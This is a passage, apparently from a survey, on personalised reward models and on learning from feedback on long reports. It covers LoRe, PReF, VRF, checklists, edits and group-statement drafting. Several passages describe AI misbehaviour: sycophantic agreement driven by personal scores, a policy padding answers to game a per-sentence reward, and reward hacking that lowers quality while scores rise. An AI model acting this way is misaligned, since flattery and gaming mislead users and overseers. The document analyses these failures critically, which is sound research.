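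Applying this method to a chatbot would take some work, because many people rate the same note but two users almost never rate the same completion. A reward model would have to predict q_y and g_y from the text, and each user would have to rate several completions before the program could estimate f_u. Because the formula gives each user a single viewpoint, it also captures only the largest division in the data. If that division is political, the formula will miss a disagreement between beginners and experts.

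This rule is best suited to contested public questions, where an answer that both sides accept is arguably fair. Their agreement doesn't make the answer true, since both sides may like the same false answer. The rule also penalizes answers that only one group needs. If 90% of low-income students and 30% of other students approve of an answer about the Pell Grant, its average approval across the two groups is 60%, so the rule ranks it below general advice that 70% of each group approves of.

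## Learning one user's preferences from a few choices

A company that records who cast each vote can fit a separate score for each user and avoid the compromises of a pooled score, but few users cast enough votes for that. When *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) trained a separate reward model for each person on a review-writing task, those models picked worse candidate reviews than a single model trained on everyone's data. Researchers therefore use data from many users to learn which tastes exist, then use one person's few choices to identify which of those tastes that person has.

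### Filling in a table of users and items

Film sites used this idea long before chatbots did. Their data can be arranged in a table with a row for each user and a column for each film, where each cell is for the score that the user would give the film. Nearly all the scores are unknown. To estimate them, the site assumes that every row is a weighted sum of the same few basic rows. The number of basic rows is the *rank* of the table. If the rank is 1, all the rows are multiples of each other. For example, if Ana's scores for three films are 4, 2 and 6, and Ben's scores for the first two are 2 and 1, then Ben's row is half of Ana's and his missing score is 3.

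Park, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Completion*, showed that pairwise votes are enough to fill in such a table. With N users, M items and a rank of k, the number of votes that each user must cast is roughly proportional to

$$k\left(1+\frac{M}{N}\right)$$

For 100,000 users, 10,000 films and a rank of 5, this comes to 5.5. If the site modelled each user alone, the figure would be kM, or 50,000. Both figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so neither is an actual number of votes. The first figure is much smaller because the site learns about the films from all users together, which leaves only a few numbers to learn about each user.

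The same formula explains why the table fails for generated text. Nearly every completion is new, so a vote between two completions adds two columns that no other user will fill. If each user casts n votes, there are 2n texts per user, and each user needs k(1 + 2n) votes, which is always more than n. At rank k = 5, users who cast 10 votes each would need to cast 105, and users who cast 100 would need to cast 1,005. More votes don't solve the problem, so developers have to replace the columns with functions that can score any text, including new text.

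### Basis rewards

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, use *basis rewards*, a small set of scoring functions that all users share but weight differently. The score of completion y for user u is

$$r_u(x,y)=w_{u,1}R_1(x,y)+\dots+w_{u,B}R_B(x,y)$$

where R₁ to R_B are the basis rewards and the w's are the user's weights, which are never negative and add up to 1.

Suppose there are two basis rewards. Response 1 scores (2, 0) on them and response 2 scores (0, 3). For a user with weights (0.8, 0.2), response 1 has a weighted score of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and response 2 has 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. The gap is 1.0, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 73% chance that she prefers response 1. For a user with weights (0.2, 0.8), the weighted scores are 0.4 and 2.4, and the chance is 12%. A single score with equal weights would predict 38% for both users.

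LoRe learns these numbers in two stages. The first starts with an existing reward model, which turns each completion into an embedding of 4,096 numbers. Training then jointly fits a layer that converts the embedding into basis rewards and a set of weights for each user in the data. It minimises the Bradley–Terry loss on all their votes, averaged within each user so that frequent voters don't dominate. The second stage handles a new user by keeping the basis rewards fixed and fitting only her weights. With five basis rewards, the shared layer contains 20,480 numbers, and each new user adds five more.

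A few choices can be informative because the program has little left to learn. If users were split evenly between the two sets of weights above, a new user's vote for response 1 would make it 86% likely that her weights were (0.8, 0.2). A second such vote on a similar pair would raise the probability to 97%.

Bose and colleagues tested how well the scores predicted votes that the program had not seen. The table gives the results for new users.

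| Dataset | Users in training + new users | Votes from each new user | One score for everyone | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very diverse tastes | 1,000 + 1,000, simulated | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| PersonalLLM, similar tastes | 1,000 + 1,000, simulated | 9 | 93.1% | 96.1% |
| Reddit summaries | 20 + 20, real | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| PRISM | 643 + 643, real | About 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

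The PersonalLLM results are the least surprising, because each simulated user is a weighted mixture of ten reward models, which is the structure LoRe assumes. In the Reddit test, LoRe's lead over the single score was 6.2 points when each training user supplied 100 votes, but only 2.4 points with 150. The PRISM result is the most impressive, because LoRe gained ten points from about four votes per person.

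Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) got a different result when they ran LoRe on PRISM in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. They trained all of a small language model (0.6 billion parameters) instead of using fixed embeddings. LoRe predicted 59.7% of new users' votes correctly, compared with 60.2% for a single score for everyone and 61.6% for their own method, VRF. They were promoting a rival method, and the different language model may explain part of the drop. Still, a developer with four votes per user should probably expect a gain of one or two points rather than ten.

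Votes may not be the best evidence about a user. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) compared several vote-based methods, including LoRe, with a ranker that was given a profile of the user's content but none of the user's votes. When choosing among 64 candidate texts, the ranker did about as well as VPL, the strongest vote-based method tested.

### Choosing questions for a new user

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar method, PReF. Its weights can be negative, so it can represent a user who dislikes what a basis reward measures.

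PReF starts with a table in which each column is a pair of answers that many users have judged. A standard technique from linear algebra splits the table into a few basic rows, and a network then learns to compute those rows from the text. Results varied much more when training started from random values instead of this split. The drawback is that real datasets rarely contain several users' votes on the same pair. PRISM was collected without such overlap, so Shenfeld and colleagues had language models simulate the users and supply 50 judgements per prompt. LoRe can train on votes that don't overlap.

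The basis rewards don't necessarily correspond to qualities we have names for, because we can blend them together and adjust everyone's weights to compensate without changing any prediction. In an experiment with simulated users, GPT-4 labelled some of PReF's basis rewards with descriptions such as "Informal vs. Formal", but the researchers had built those differences into the users.

For a new user, PReF picks the pair of responses for which her choice is hardest to predict from the information it has about her weights. If all her choices so far were between pairs that differ in the first basis reward, the next pair will differ mainly in the second. In simulations, 15 pairs chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. Using more than six basis rewards added little benefit.

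In the test with real people, 28 volunteers each made 30 choices. PReF used the first 15 to fit each volunteer's weights. In the other 15, volunteers chose between an answer from GPT-4o and a version of that answer tailored to them. They preferred the tailored version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57% to 77%). This is encouraging, because the basis rewards came entirely from simulated users. But no volunteer saw answers tailored to somebody else, so part of the 67% may reflect changes that most people would have liked.

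### Getting more from each choice

In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz and colleagues get more information from each choice by showing the user what the program inferred from it and letting her correct the inferences. Suppose a woman chooses *The Color Purple* over *Meet the Spartans*, a parody. The program displays three inferences, one of which might be that she likes emotional films. In one version of the experiment, people confirmed or removed each inference. In another, they adjusted each one on a five-level scale from wanting to skip such films to loving them.

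The corrections supply a target for each of her weights. If the program twice infers a liking for emotional films with a strength of 0.6, and she confirms it once and removes it once, the target is (0.6 + 0)/2 = 0.3, before some rescaling. The program then finds the weights θ that minimise

$$\text{Bradley–Terry loss}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2+\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta-\bar\theta\rVert^2$$

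where θ̄ is the list of targets, λ penalises large weights and μ sets how much the corrections count.

In each experiment, about 450 real people each made 20 choices about moral dilemmas or films. Restricting the model to ten named dimensions instead of ten random ones raised its accuracy on held-out choices by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Letting people confirm or remove the model's inferences added another 4.5 points for dilemmas but nothing for films. The five-level scale added 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films. Corrections helped most after the first few choices and less as people made more choices.

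People also preferred the profiles that included their corrections, even in the film experiment, where confirming and removing didn't improve the predictions. So a company can't check a profile just by asking the user whether it looks right.

Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, use the requests that people make after a first answer, such as asking for something shorter or for the missing steps of a derivation. For each past session, the program records the language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while writing, for the first answer and for a later answer that followed the user's requests. It subtracts the first set from the second and averages the differences over S sessions:

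$$v_u=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\left(h_s^{\text{later}}-h_s^{\text{first}}\right)$$

Suppose three sessions produce changes of (1, 0.5), (1, −0.7) and (1, 0.2). Their average is (1, 0). The first number stays at 1 because the user pushed the answer in the same direction each time, while the topic-specific changes in the second number cancel out. When she asks a new question, the program adds a small multiple of this average to the activations. This requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial products don't give to outside developers.

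Language models simulated the 40 users from profiles based on real people's public LinkedIn pages, and each simulated user held 60 conversations with the assistant. Another language model, given the same profile, judged answers on new topics. The best setting raised an 8-billion-parameter model's Elo rating from 1364 to 1605, a difference that corresponds to winning about 80% of comparisons.

For five of the users, Wang and colleagues also steered the model in directions taken from other users, a control that PReF's experiment lacked. A user's own direction did better by only 32 to 105 points, depending on the settings and model size, which corresponds to winning 55–65% of comparisons. Much of the improvement probably came from changes that any of the simulated users would have liked. Sixty conversations are also a much longer history than most new users have.

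### Unusual users

A user's weights can only combine what the basis rewards measure. If none of the basis rewards responds to cited sources, no set of weights can represent a user's preference for them, however often she votes. LoRe also rules out negative weights. If a user dislikes what one basis reward measures, LoRe can give that reward a weight of 0, but it can't represent her dislike unless another basis reward measures the opposite.

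Rare tastes have little influence on the basis rewards, because few training votes reflect them. The people a pooled score serves worst may therefore benefit least from personalisation. The experiments hardly test this. Bose and colleagues divided PRISM's participants at random, so the new users were similar on average to those in training. Fitting new users can still be hard. In Lee and colleagues' test on the most diverse simulated users, PReF predicted 94.4% of votes correctly for users in the training data but only 81.1% for new users. A single score for everyone predicted 90.5% correctly for the new users.

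### Too few clicks and changing tastes

Weights fitted to only a few votes can also be inaccurate. In the two-weight example, if a new user votes once for response 1, LoRe's best-fitting weights are (1, 0), because any weight on the second basis reward would make her vote less likely. These weights imply that she cares nothing about the second quality, based on a single vote. Votes can also be misleading, since about 18% of users with weights of (0.8, 0.2) would choose response 2 at least twice in three such votes and appear to have the opposite preference.

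PReF reduces this problem by penalising large weights. The penalty pulls the weights of a user with few votes towards 0, which would make her indifferent between all texts. Pulling them towards the average user's weights would probably be a better default.

VRF estimates a range of possible tastes for each user, which is wide after three votes and narrower after 19 consistent ones. It also makes less confident predictions when the basis rewards disagree:

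$$P(y^+\succ y^-)\approx\sigma\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right)$$

Here m is the weighted average of the gaps between the two texts on each basis reward, and v is the weighted variance of those gaps. For the user with weights (0.8, 0.2), the gaps are 2 and −3, so m is 1 and v is 4. Accounting for v lowers her predicted chance of choosing response 1 from 73% to 65%. On PRISM, predicted probabilities differed from actual vote shares by an average of 2.7 percentage points with VRF, compared with 8.4 for a single score.

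Users' tastes can also change, but LoRe and PReF give a vote from last year the same weight as one from today. If a user chose detailed answers 40 times and has since chosen short ones ten times, 80% of the votes still favour detail. A developer could halve the weight of a vote for every ten that follow it, so that the ten recent votes would count for 52% of the total. The estimate would then adapt faster but would depend on fewer votes, which makes overfitting worse.

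Some apparent changes in a user's preferences depend on the task. Someone may want terse answers at work and chatty ones at home. Averaging weights of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) gives (0.5, 0.5), which suits neither situation. UPSHIFT has the same weakness, because opposite requests cancel out in its average. Lee and colleagues leave task-dependent and changing preferences to future work, and none of these experiments followed users long enough to measure how their tastes changed.

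### Does a personal score reward agreement?

A common objection to personal scores is that a model trained on one will tell the user what she wants to hear. When users with opposite views ask the same neutral question, their votes for the answers they already believe tend to cancel out in a pooled score, but a personal score uses only one user's votes, which all favor the same view. Suppose the two basis rewards measure accuracy and agreement with the user, and response 1 is accurate but disagrees with her, while response 2 is wrong but agrees. The user with weights (0.2, 0.8) would choose the wrong answer 88% of the time, and a policy trained on her score would learn to give it.

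Some evidence supports this concern, though it comes from profiles placed in the prompt rather than from learned scores. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

One reply is that agreement is often correct, and that people favour it less than the objection implies. In three datasets of human votes, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak overall preference for the more agreeable response, and it was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. But these results pool votes across users, so the average preference could be weak even if some users strongly reward agreement.

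Another reply is that personalisation doesn't have to make a model agree more with its user. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and used them as context for several models. Agreement rose in most models but did not change significantly in GPT 5.1.

Developers can also limit personalisation by letting users' votes determine the weights for length, tone and format, while keeping a minimum weight on accuracy for everyone. In the example, response 1 scores higher only if the weight on accuracy is above 0.6. A minimum weight requires a basis reward that measures accuracy, and users' votes alone may not produce one, because people often can't tell which answer is correct.

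## Feedback on long outputs

A vote on a twenty-paragraph report gives a developer little information about any one paragraph, because the other nineteen also affect the result. Readers can vote on each paragraph separately, but the winning paragraphs may then contradict each other. Researchers have therefore looked for feedback that is more specific than a single vote but still takes into account how the paragraphs fit together.

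### How a fault disappears in a long report

Suppose the appeal of every paragraph varies from draft to draft with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and a faulty paragraph, such as one with a wrong dosage, loses 1 unit. A reader compares two drafts and picks the one with the higher total. If each draft has n paragraphs, the difference between the totals averages 1 and has a standard deviation of √(2n), so the sound draft wins with probability

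$$P=\Phi\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{2n}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The sound version wins 76% of votes when readers compare single paragraphs, but only 56% when the paragraph sits in a 20-paragraph report.

It takes about 0.96/(P − 0.5)² votes to distinguish a win rate of P from 50% with 95% confidence. That is about 14 votes for the single paragraph and 240 for the report. Each extra paragraph adds roughly 12 votes to the number needed. Even then, the developer learns only that one draft is worse, not which paragraph made it worse.

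Votes on long texts are also slow to collect. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) paid experts about $31 an hour to rank research reports, and each ranking of three reports took 45 to 50 minutes. If we count a ranking as three pairwise votes, 240 votes would take about 63 hours and cost nearly $2,000.

The example assumes that readers add up the appeal of the paragraphs. Real readers may reject a whole report over one glaring mistake, or skip the paragraph that contains it. The dilution also depends on the other paragraphs differing between the two drafts. If they are identical, they can't affect the vote, and the sound version again wins 76% of the time.

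### When readers vote on the parts

The obvious remedy is to ask about each part separately. Suppose three readers judge three statements in a medical report, and all accept that the treatment is warranted only if the evidence is reliable and applies to the patient.

| Reader | The evidence is reliable | It applies here | So recommend the treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Emil | Yes | No | No |
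| Farah | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reader is consistent, but a report that follows the majority on every statement contradicts itself. It states both premises but denies the conclusion that everyone agrees follows from them.

Changing how the votes are counted won't solve this problem. In 2002, Christian List and Philip Pettit proved an impossibility theorem on judgement aggregation, the problem of combining several people's judgements on connected statements. They showed that no rule can always produce a complete and consistent set of judgements if it accepts any consistent set of opinions, gives every reader equal weight, and decides every statement in the same way from the votes on that statement alone.

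A developer can avoid the contradiction by giving up one of these conditions. If readers vote only on the premises and the conclusion follows by logic, the report recommends the treatment, although two of the three readers oppose it. If they vote only on the conclusion, the report advises against the treatment but can't give a reason that a majority accepts. A third option is to include a statement, or its denial, only if more than two-thirds of readers accept it. This prevents the contradiction. If all three contradictory judgements passed that threshold, fewer than a third of readers would reject each one, so at least one reader would accept all three, which no consistent reader does. In the example, however, no statement or denial gets more than two-thirds, so the report would be empty.

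A reward model that scores paragraphs one at a time can also give high scores to two paragraphs that don't belong in the same report. Some judgement of the whole text is therefore still necessary, even if it provides little information about the parts.

### How people judge long answers

Even experts often disagree when they judge long answers. Hwang and colleagues had two experts judge each of 600 pairs of reports on computer science questions. The experts could call a tie and gave the same verdict on 55.0% of the pairs. For other benchmarks of research reports, Hwang and colleagues list agreement rates between 68% and 84%. In *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026), which tests reports based on text and images, experts agreed 69.8% of the time.

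These percentages aren't directly comparable, partly because the studies treat ties differently. Hwang and colleagues write that their figure rises to 82.9% if pairs that only one expert called a tie get half credit. But even half credit for every disagreement would bring the total to only 77.5%, so they must have counted more generously. If they gave full credit for those pairs, the experts picked opposite winners in about 17% of all pairs. Agreement also depends on which systems people compare. It rose substantially when Hwang and colleagues restricted the comparison to one strong, one middling and one weak system.

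Some of the disagreement comes from experts valuing different things. One expert tended to prefer reports they had rated as relevant and complete, while another gave more weight to whether citations supported the claims. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) had already reached the same conclusion in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*. They asked experts in seven fields to compare answers and explain their choices, which took 15 to 30 minutes per question. In the four fields with more than one expert, agreement ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

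They then compared 50 of the experts' explanations with 50 from non-experts who had judged answers for an earlier system, WebGPT. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the non-experts 20 times. Completeness was a decisive reason in 12 of the experts' explanations and 6 of the non-experts'. Both groups most often chose the answer that was easier to understand. The comparison is rough because the two groups judged different questions.

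The non-experts were also more likely to favour short, direct answers, even when those answers left something out. Reward models often learn the opposite preference, for longer answers. The safest assumption is probably that length can win or lose votes, depending on the readers and how much time they have.

Presentation matters as well. Hwang and colleagues put all reports into one format to avoid stylistic bias, but experts still ranked reports from one product, Elicit, lower than the automatic scores did. The researchers suspect that the reformatting spoiled the reports' intended presentation. Excluding Elicit raised the correlation between the expert and automatic rankings of the systems from 0.40 to 0.70.

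The same experiments confirm that an overall preference is a poor guide to any particular quality. An automatic score for coverage, the share of necessary points that a report includes, agreed with experts' overall verdicts on only 25% of 60 pairs, but with the same experts' direct ratings of coverage on 58%. Developers who want to know whether reports are complete should therefore ask raters about completeness directly.

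### Marks on sentences

If a reader marks the faulty sentence, the learner no longer has to work out which part of the report was wrong. In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) calculate how much such detailed feedback can help in a simplified problem. A learner has to find a hidden sequence of L correct steps, choosing each step from S possible versions. The last column gives the result for L = 5 and S = 10.

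| What the feedback reveals | How the difficulty grows | L = 5, S = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether every step is correct | S^L | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | S × L | 50 |
| The correct version of the first wrong step | L | 5 |
| All the correct steps | Constant | 1 |

A learner that is told only whether an output is right or wrong may have to try every combination of steps. If the feedback identifies the first wrong step, the learner can work out one step at a time, with at most about ten attempts for each. These figures omit constant factors, so they show the scale of the difference rather than the actual number of attempts.

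The gain for a real report would be much smaller, because reports have many good versions and a vote gives some credit to a report that is mostly right. But the order of the rows matches Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment with planted errors, in which more specific feedback also helped more.

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), annotators marked irrelevant or repetitive passages, false statements and missing information in a model's answers. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each kind of fault. During training, the policy received a reward at the end of each passage instead of one score at the end of the answer. Human judges found fewer errors of each kind in this policy's answers than in those of a policy trained on whole-answer preferences.

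Suppose an answer has four sentences and only the third is false. Scoring each true sentence +1 and each false one −1 gives +1, +1, −1, +1, so training discourages the third sentence and encourages the others. But the policy can then raise its total from 2 to 5 by adding three trivial true sentences. Averaging over sentences would only partly remove this reward for length, since the average would still rise from 0.50 to 0.71. Training therefore also needs a penalty for irrelevant material.

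Readers mark few passages in long reports. In *Deep Research Comparator* (2025), 17 students and researchers could vote on pairs of reports, highlight passages to approve or reject, and judge the steps the system took while researching. They submitted 176 questions and marked 593 passages, an average of fewer than two per report. Most sentences therefore had no mark, which could mean that they were fine or that nobody had read them closely.

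Judgements of the steps didn't match judgements of the reports. GPT Researcher won the most votes for its reports, but people approved of only 75% of its steps, compared with about 90% for the two other systems. *Deep Research Comparator* attributes this to the brief, loosely ordered messages with which GPT Researcher described its work. The passage marks came closer to the votes: people approved of 89% of the marked passages from GPT Researcher, 90% from the second-placed system and 79% from the third. (These rates assume that the paper's table swaps the headings for passages and steps, since the counts under "text span" reproduce the step approval rates given elsewhere.)

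### Edits

Unlike a single vote on a whole report, an edit produces a pair of versions that differ only where the user made changes. If a user rewrites one paragraph of a 20-paragraph report, the other 19 are the same in both versions.

DPO takes advantage of this automatically. The score it implies for a report is a sum over tokens:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\sum_t\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\rho(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}+\text{a term that depends only on }x$$

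Here y_t is token t and y_{<t} is the text before it. Every token before the edit follows the same text in both versions, so its terms cancel exactly. Tokens after the edit are the same but follow slightly different text, so their terms cancel only approximately. So nearly all the training signal falls on the words the user changed.

A user who corrects a date in the second paragraph of a report and leaves the 18 paragraphs below it unchanged may have approved of them or stopped reading. Treating unchanged text as good would reward the parts that users skip. A product could reduce this problem by recording how far the user scrolled and counting only the paragraphs that appeared on the screen.

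Edits can also make a report inconsistent. If a user corrects a dose in the summary but not in the table further down, training the policy to prefer the edited version over the original teaches it the right dose, but also rewards a report that contradicts itself.

### Checklists of criteria

A checklist turns one difficult judgement into many easier ones, such as whether a report covers the main side effects. *CompareDR* (2026) has 776 criteria for scoring reports one at a time and another 323 for comparing two reports. For reports from nine systems, a language model makes 6,984 ratings and 23,256 comparisons, counting both orders of each pair. People work mainly on the checklist. Three reviewers decide whether to keep, revise or remove each criterion before scoring begins.

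The results in *MMDeepResearch-Bench* suggest that a structured evaluation works better than a general instruction to pick a winner. Three experts from a group of twelve judged each pair of outputs. A simple LLM judge agreed with the majority of the three in 61.2% of cases, and the full evaluation system did so in 73.5%. The experts agreed with one another less often, in 69.8% of cases, but a majority of three is less erratic than an individual and therefore easier to match, so the system's higher figure doesn't show that it judges better than an expert.

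Scoring reports with a checklist still requires choosing weights for the criteria. Suppose report A covers nine of ten necessary points and supports 60% of its claims, while report B covers seven points and supports 90%. With equal weights, A scores 0.75 and B scores 0.80. If coverage counts three times as much as support, A scores 0.83 and B scores 0.75. Experts disagree about such weights, so part of the disagreement that would have appeared in their votes appears in the choice of weights instead.

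Combining criteria helps, however. Hwang and colleagues averaged four automatic scores, for coverage, relevance and two aspects of citations. The average matched experts' overall verdicts on 51.6% of pairs, nearly as often as the experts agreed with each other. No single score matched them on more than 47.3%.

Developers can also learn the criteria from votes, as in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026). Its 16 annotators read two reports in full and chose the one that better met the need behind the question. To qualify, they had to agree with a set of reference answers at least 80% of the time. This test removes careless annotators, but it may also remove careful ones who have different priorities from the people who wrote the reference answers.

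### Written comments without a score

A comment such as "thorough, but the conclusion ignores the costs" contains praise and criticism that a single score would merge. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, train a policy on the comments themselves. The policy learns to produce an answer from two inputs, the prompt and the comment that the answer received. In use, the developer places a favourable comment before the prompt, and the policy writes an answer likely to earn it. In the ideal case, the probability of completion y given prompt x and comment c is

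$$\pi(y\mid x,c)\propto\rho(y\mid x)\,P(c\mid x,y)$$

where ρ is the starting model and P(c|x,y) is the chance that the completion would attract that comment. Suppose the starting model writes a shallow answer 90% of the time and a thorough one 10% of the time, and people call 5% of shallow answers and 80% of thorough ones "thorough and accurate". With that comment in front of the prompt, the chance of a thorough answer rises from 10% to 64%.

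On five mathematics tests, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way did about as well as one trained on scores with GRPO, answering 38.7% of questions correctly on average compared with 38.4%. The method still relies partly on scores. To prepare the data, Luo and colleagues picked one correct and one incorrect answer per question and used scores to decide which comments counted as favourable.

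All the comments came from a language model. Training on comments in the style of ordinary users gave results 2.5 points lower than training on comments in the style of a professional reviewer, but still 5.8 points above the untrained model. When the favourable comments praised concise answers, the policy wrote shorter answers, received more praise for brevity and shortened them again, which made training unstable. A model trained this way to write reports could leave out necessary detail even if no commenter asked for that.

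Comments are also easy to misread. "Too long" may refer to the report, the introduction or one sentence. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026) reduces this risk with TRACE, a program that treats each interpretation as a guess. TRACE extracts a possible requirement from a comment, produces several outputs that satisfy it, and adopts the requirement only if the user's responses to those outputs don't contradict it.

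In a simulated film-recommendation task, TRACE satisfied the user in 73% of cases when it could show 20 outputs, and in 86% when it could show 60. The best competing method reached 42% and 48%. Adopting every extracted requirement at once succeeded only 23% of the time, compared with 90% for TRACE in its usual configuration. When Li and colleagues corrupted half of the extracted requirements, success fell to 8% for adopting them all and 60% for TRACE.

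A simulated user will look at 20 recommendations, but few people would read 20 drafts of a report. With one test per requirement instead of five, TRACE needed an average of 4.4 rounds of feedback, which is closer to what a real user might accept, and succeeded 65% of the time.

In a test on travel plans, the longest outputs in the study, TRACE identified all of the user's stated requirements in 84% and 86% of cases with two different language models as writers. But the smaller model's plans passed every check only 16% of the time, compared with 90% for the larger model's. When a long output disappoints a user, the cause may therefore be poor writing or planning rather than a misunderstanding of the feedback.

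### Stopping when more work won't help

A system that shows early drafts can learn from which draft a user keeps, and in principle it could stop as soon as the user is satisfied. *FrankenReport* (Jiang, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) instead has the program decide when to stop, by predicting for each section whether further work would noticeably improve it.

Their program first writes a quick sketch of every section from the language model's own knowledge, which takes about 16 seconds. It can then check a section against one round of search results, or run a full research process that costs about four times as much as the check. A smaller language model reads the current draft y_s and predicts the average gain in quality Q from moving to a later stage t:

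$$\text{expected gain}=\mathbb{E}\big[Q(y_t)-Q(y_s)\mid \text{request, section plan, } y_s\big]$$

In one example, the sketch about the musician Jimmy Zavala had too little information on his early life, so more research was worthwhile. A sketch about the Sahara already gave the essentials, so the program stopped there.

The sketch predicted the full process's gains in organisation well, with a correlation of 0.87 between predicted and actual gains, but the correlation for factual accuracy was only 0.28. The program may therefore stop early on a section that is well organised but factually wrong. Jiang and colleagues also report that 10% of the research budget achieved over 90% of the full system's performance on coherence. The full process raised average coherence only from 4.39 to 4.48 on a five-point scale, which makes this result less impressive.

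A hundred people rated the three drafts of each section. They gave the full version the highest rating most often, but sometimes preferred the sketch. Agreement was mild, at 0.43, where 1 would be perfect. The program adapts to individuals by giving each user weights for five qualities, much like the weights on basis rewards. A user who cares mostly about clarity may get a clear but thin sketch rather than the full version.

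The program learned the weights of simulated users within about ten choices. When Jiang and colleagues replayed the real participants' ratings in order, learning each person's weights raised the rating of the selected drafts by only 0.042 points out of five. Fitting the weights to all of a person's ratings, including those the program was trying to predict, raised the rating by 0.119. Most participants had rated no more than five topics, so a longer history might help. The choice of what to show also limits what the program can learn, because a user who sees only the sketch can't reveal that she would have preferred the full version.

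Written reasons were more useful. Given a summary of a person's past ratings and explanations, a language model picked that person's favourite of three drafts 67.6% of the time, while always guessing the most common favourite was right 40.6% of the time. All three drafts must be written before the model can choose, so this method improves the choice without saving any work.

### Crediting one rating to several aspects

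Some products will only ever get one rating for a whole text. Roy, Capponi and Goyal (2026), in *PREFER*, try to learn from such ratings which aspects of a product a shopper wants to read about in a summary of its reviews. They group review sentences into ten aspects, and record how much of each summary concerns each one. After a rating, the weight on aspect k changes to

$$w_k^{\text{new}}\propto w_k\,e^{\eta\,(f-b)\,z_k}$$

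Here f is the rating, b the user's average rating, z_k the share of the summary devoted to aspect k, and η the learning rate. Suppose a summary is 70% about scent, 20% about packaging and 10% about price, and the three aspects start with equal weights. If the user rates the summary 0.3 above their average and η = 1, the weights become 37%, 32% and 31%.

One rating thus gives most of the credit to scent, even if the user liked the summary for its one sentence on price. Only further summaries with a different mix can correct the mistake. The program therefore adds some randomness when it selects review sentences, particularly in the early rounds. In a simulation where the user's interests changed, the program adapted better with this randomness than without it.

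In one study, 61 participants read a scenario describing what someone wanted from a film or show, then compared a summary tailored to the scenario with a general one. They chose the tailored summary in 69.9% of 259 comparisons. This is good evidence that tailored summaries are useful, but it doesn't show that the program can learn what to include, because the scenario supplied that information.

Roy and colleagues tested the learning only on simulated users. The results were strong when the simulated ratings used the same ten aspects as the program. But when a separate language model rated the summaries, learning raised the average rating by 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.002 to 0.049. The aspects describe only content, so if a user lowered a rating because of clumsy wording, the lower rating would count against the topics the summary covered.

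### Drafting a statement for a group

When a text has to represent the views of several people, a program can draft complete statements and let the group vote on each one as a whole. This avoids the contradictory report in the medical example if each draft is consistent. Dina, Emil and Farah might all accept a statement that the treatment is promising but that they disagree about the evidence and whether it applies.

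*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a system built at Google DeepMind. Members of a small group write down their opinions on a political question, and a language model drafts several group statements. A reward model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a simulated election selects the winner. The members then criticise the winning statement, and the language model revises it.

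Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups' views tended to converge after the discussion. The criticisms are valuable because they identify what a member can't accept, which a ranking of whole statements would leave unclear. But people may endorse a statement because it is vague, so high support doesn't prove that they agree on anything specific.

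*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) drafts several statements instead of one, so that minorities get statements of their own. For 100 people and five statements, a language model looks for a statement that some group of 20 people would strongly support. The program sets those 20 people aside and repeats the process with the remaining 80. In a trial about how far chatbots should adapt to their users, 93 of 100 US participants felt that the five statements represented them mostly or perfectly.

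Both methods rely on a model's predictions of what people would think of statements they haven't read. An error in those predictions could eliminate a good draft before anyone saw it, and the final vote wouldn't reveal the mistake. A developer could check for this by occasionally showing the group a draft that the simulated election had rejected.

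## Training on the learned score and checking the result

Training makes high-scoring completions more likely, including those that the reward model overrates. Suppose a score is the sum of a completion's true quality and an error, each with a standard deviation of 1. If a program keeps the highest-scoring of four completions, the average score rises by 1.46, but quality rises by only 0.73 and the rest is error. Repeated training makes this worse, and reward hacking can eventually lower quality while the score keeps rising. Meta and OpenAI have both reported products in which training on user signals went wrong in roughly this way.

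### Meta's training on Love reactions

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how Meta trained its chatbot, Meta AI, on the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. They wanted a signal that was plentiful enough for training, easy to interpret and linked to long-term satisfaction. To test the link to satisfaction, they checked which new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. Hearts had a stronger positive correlation with staying active than thumbs-up did, and thumbs-down had a negative correlation. The analysis controlled for how much people used the chatbot on their first day, but it doesn't show that earning more hearts would keep more users, since someone who already likes the product will probably both give hearts and come back.

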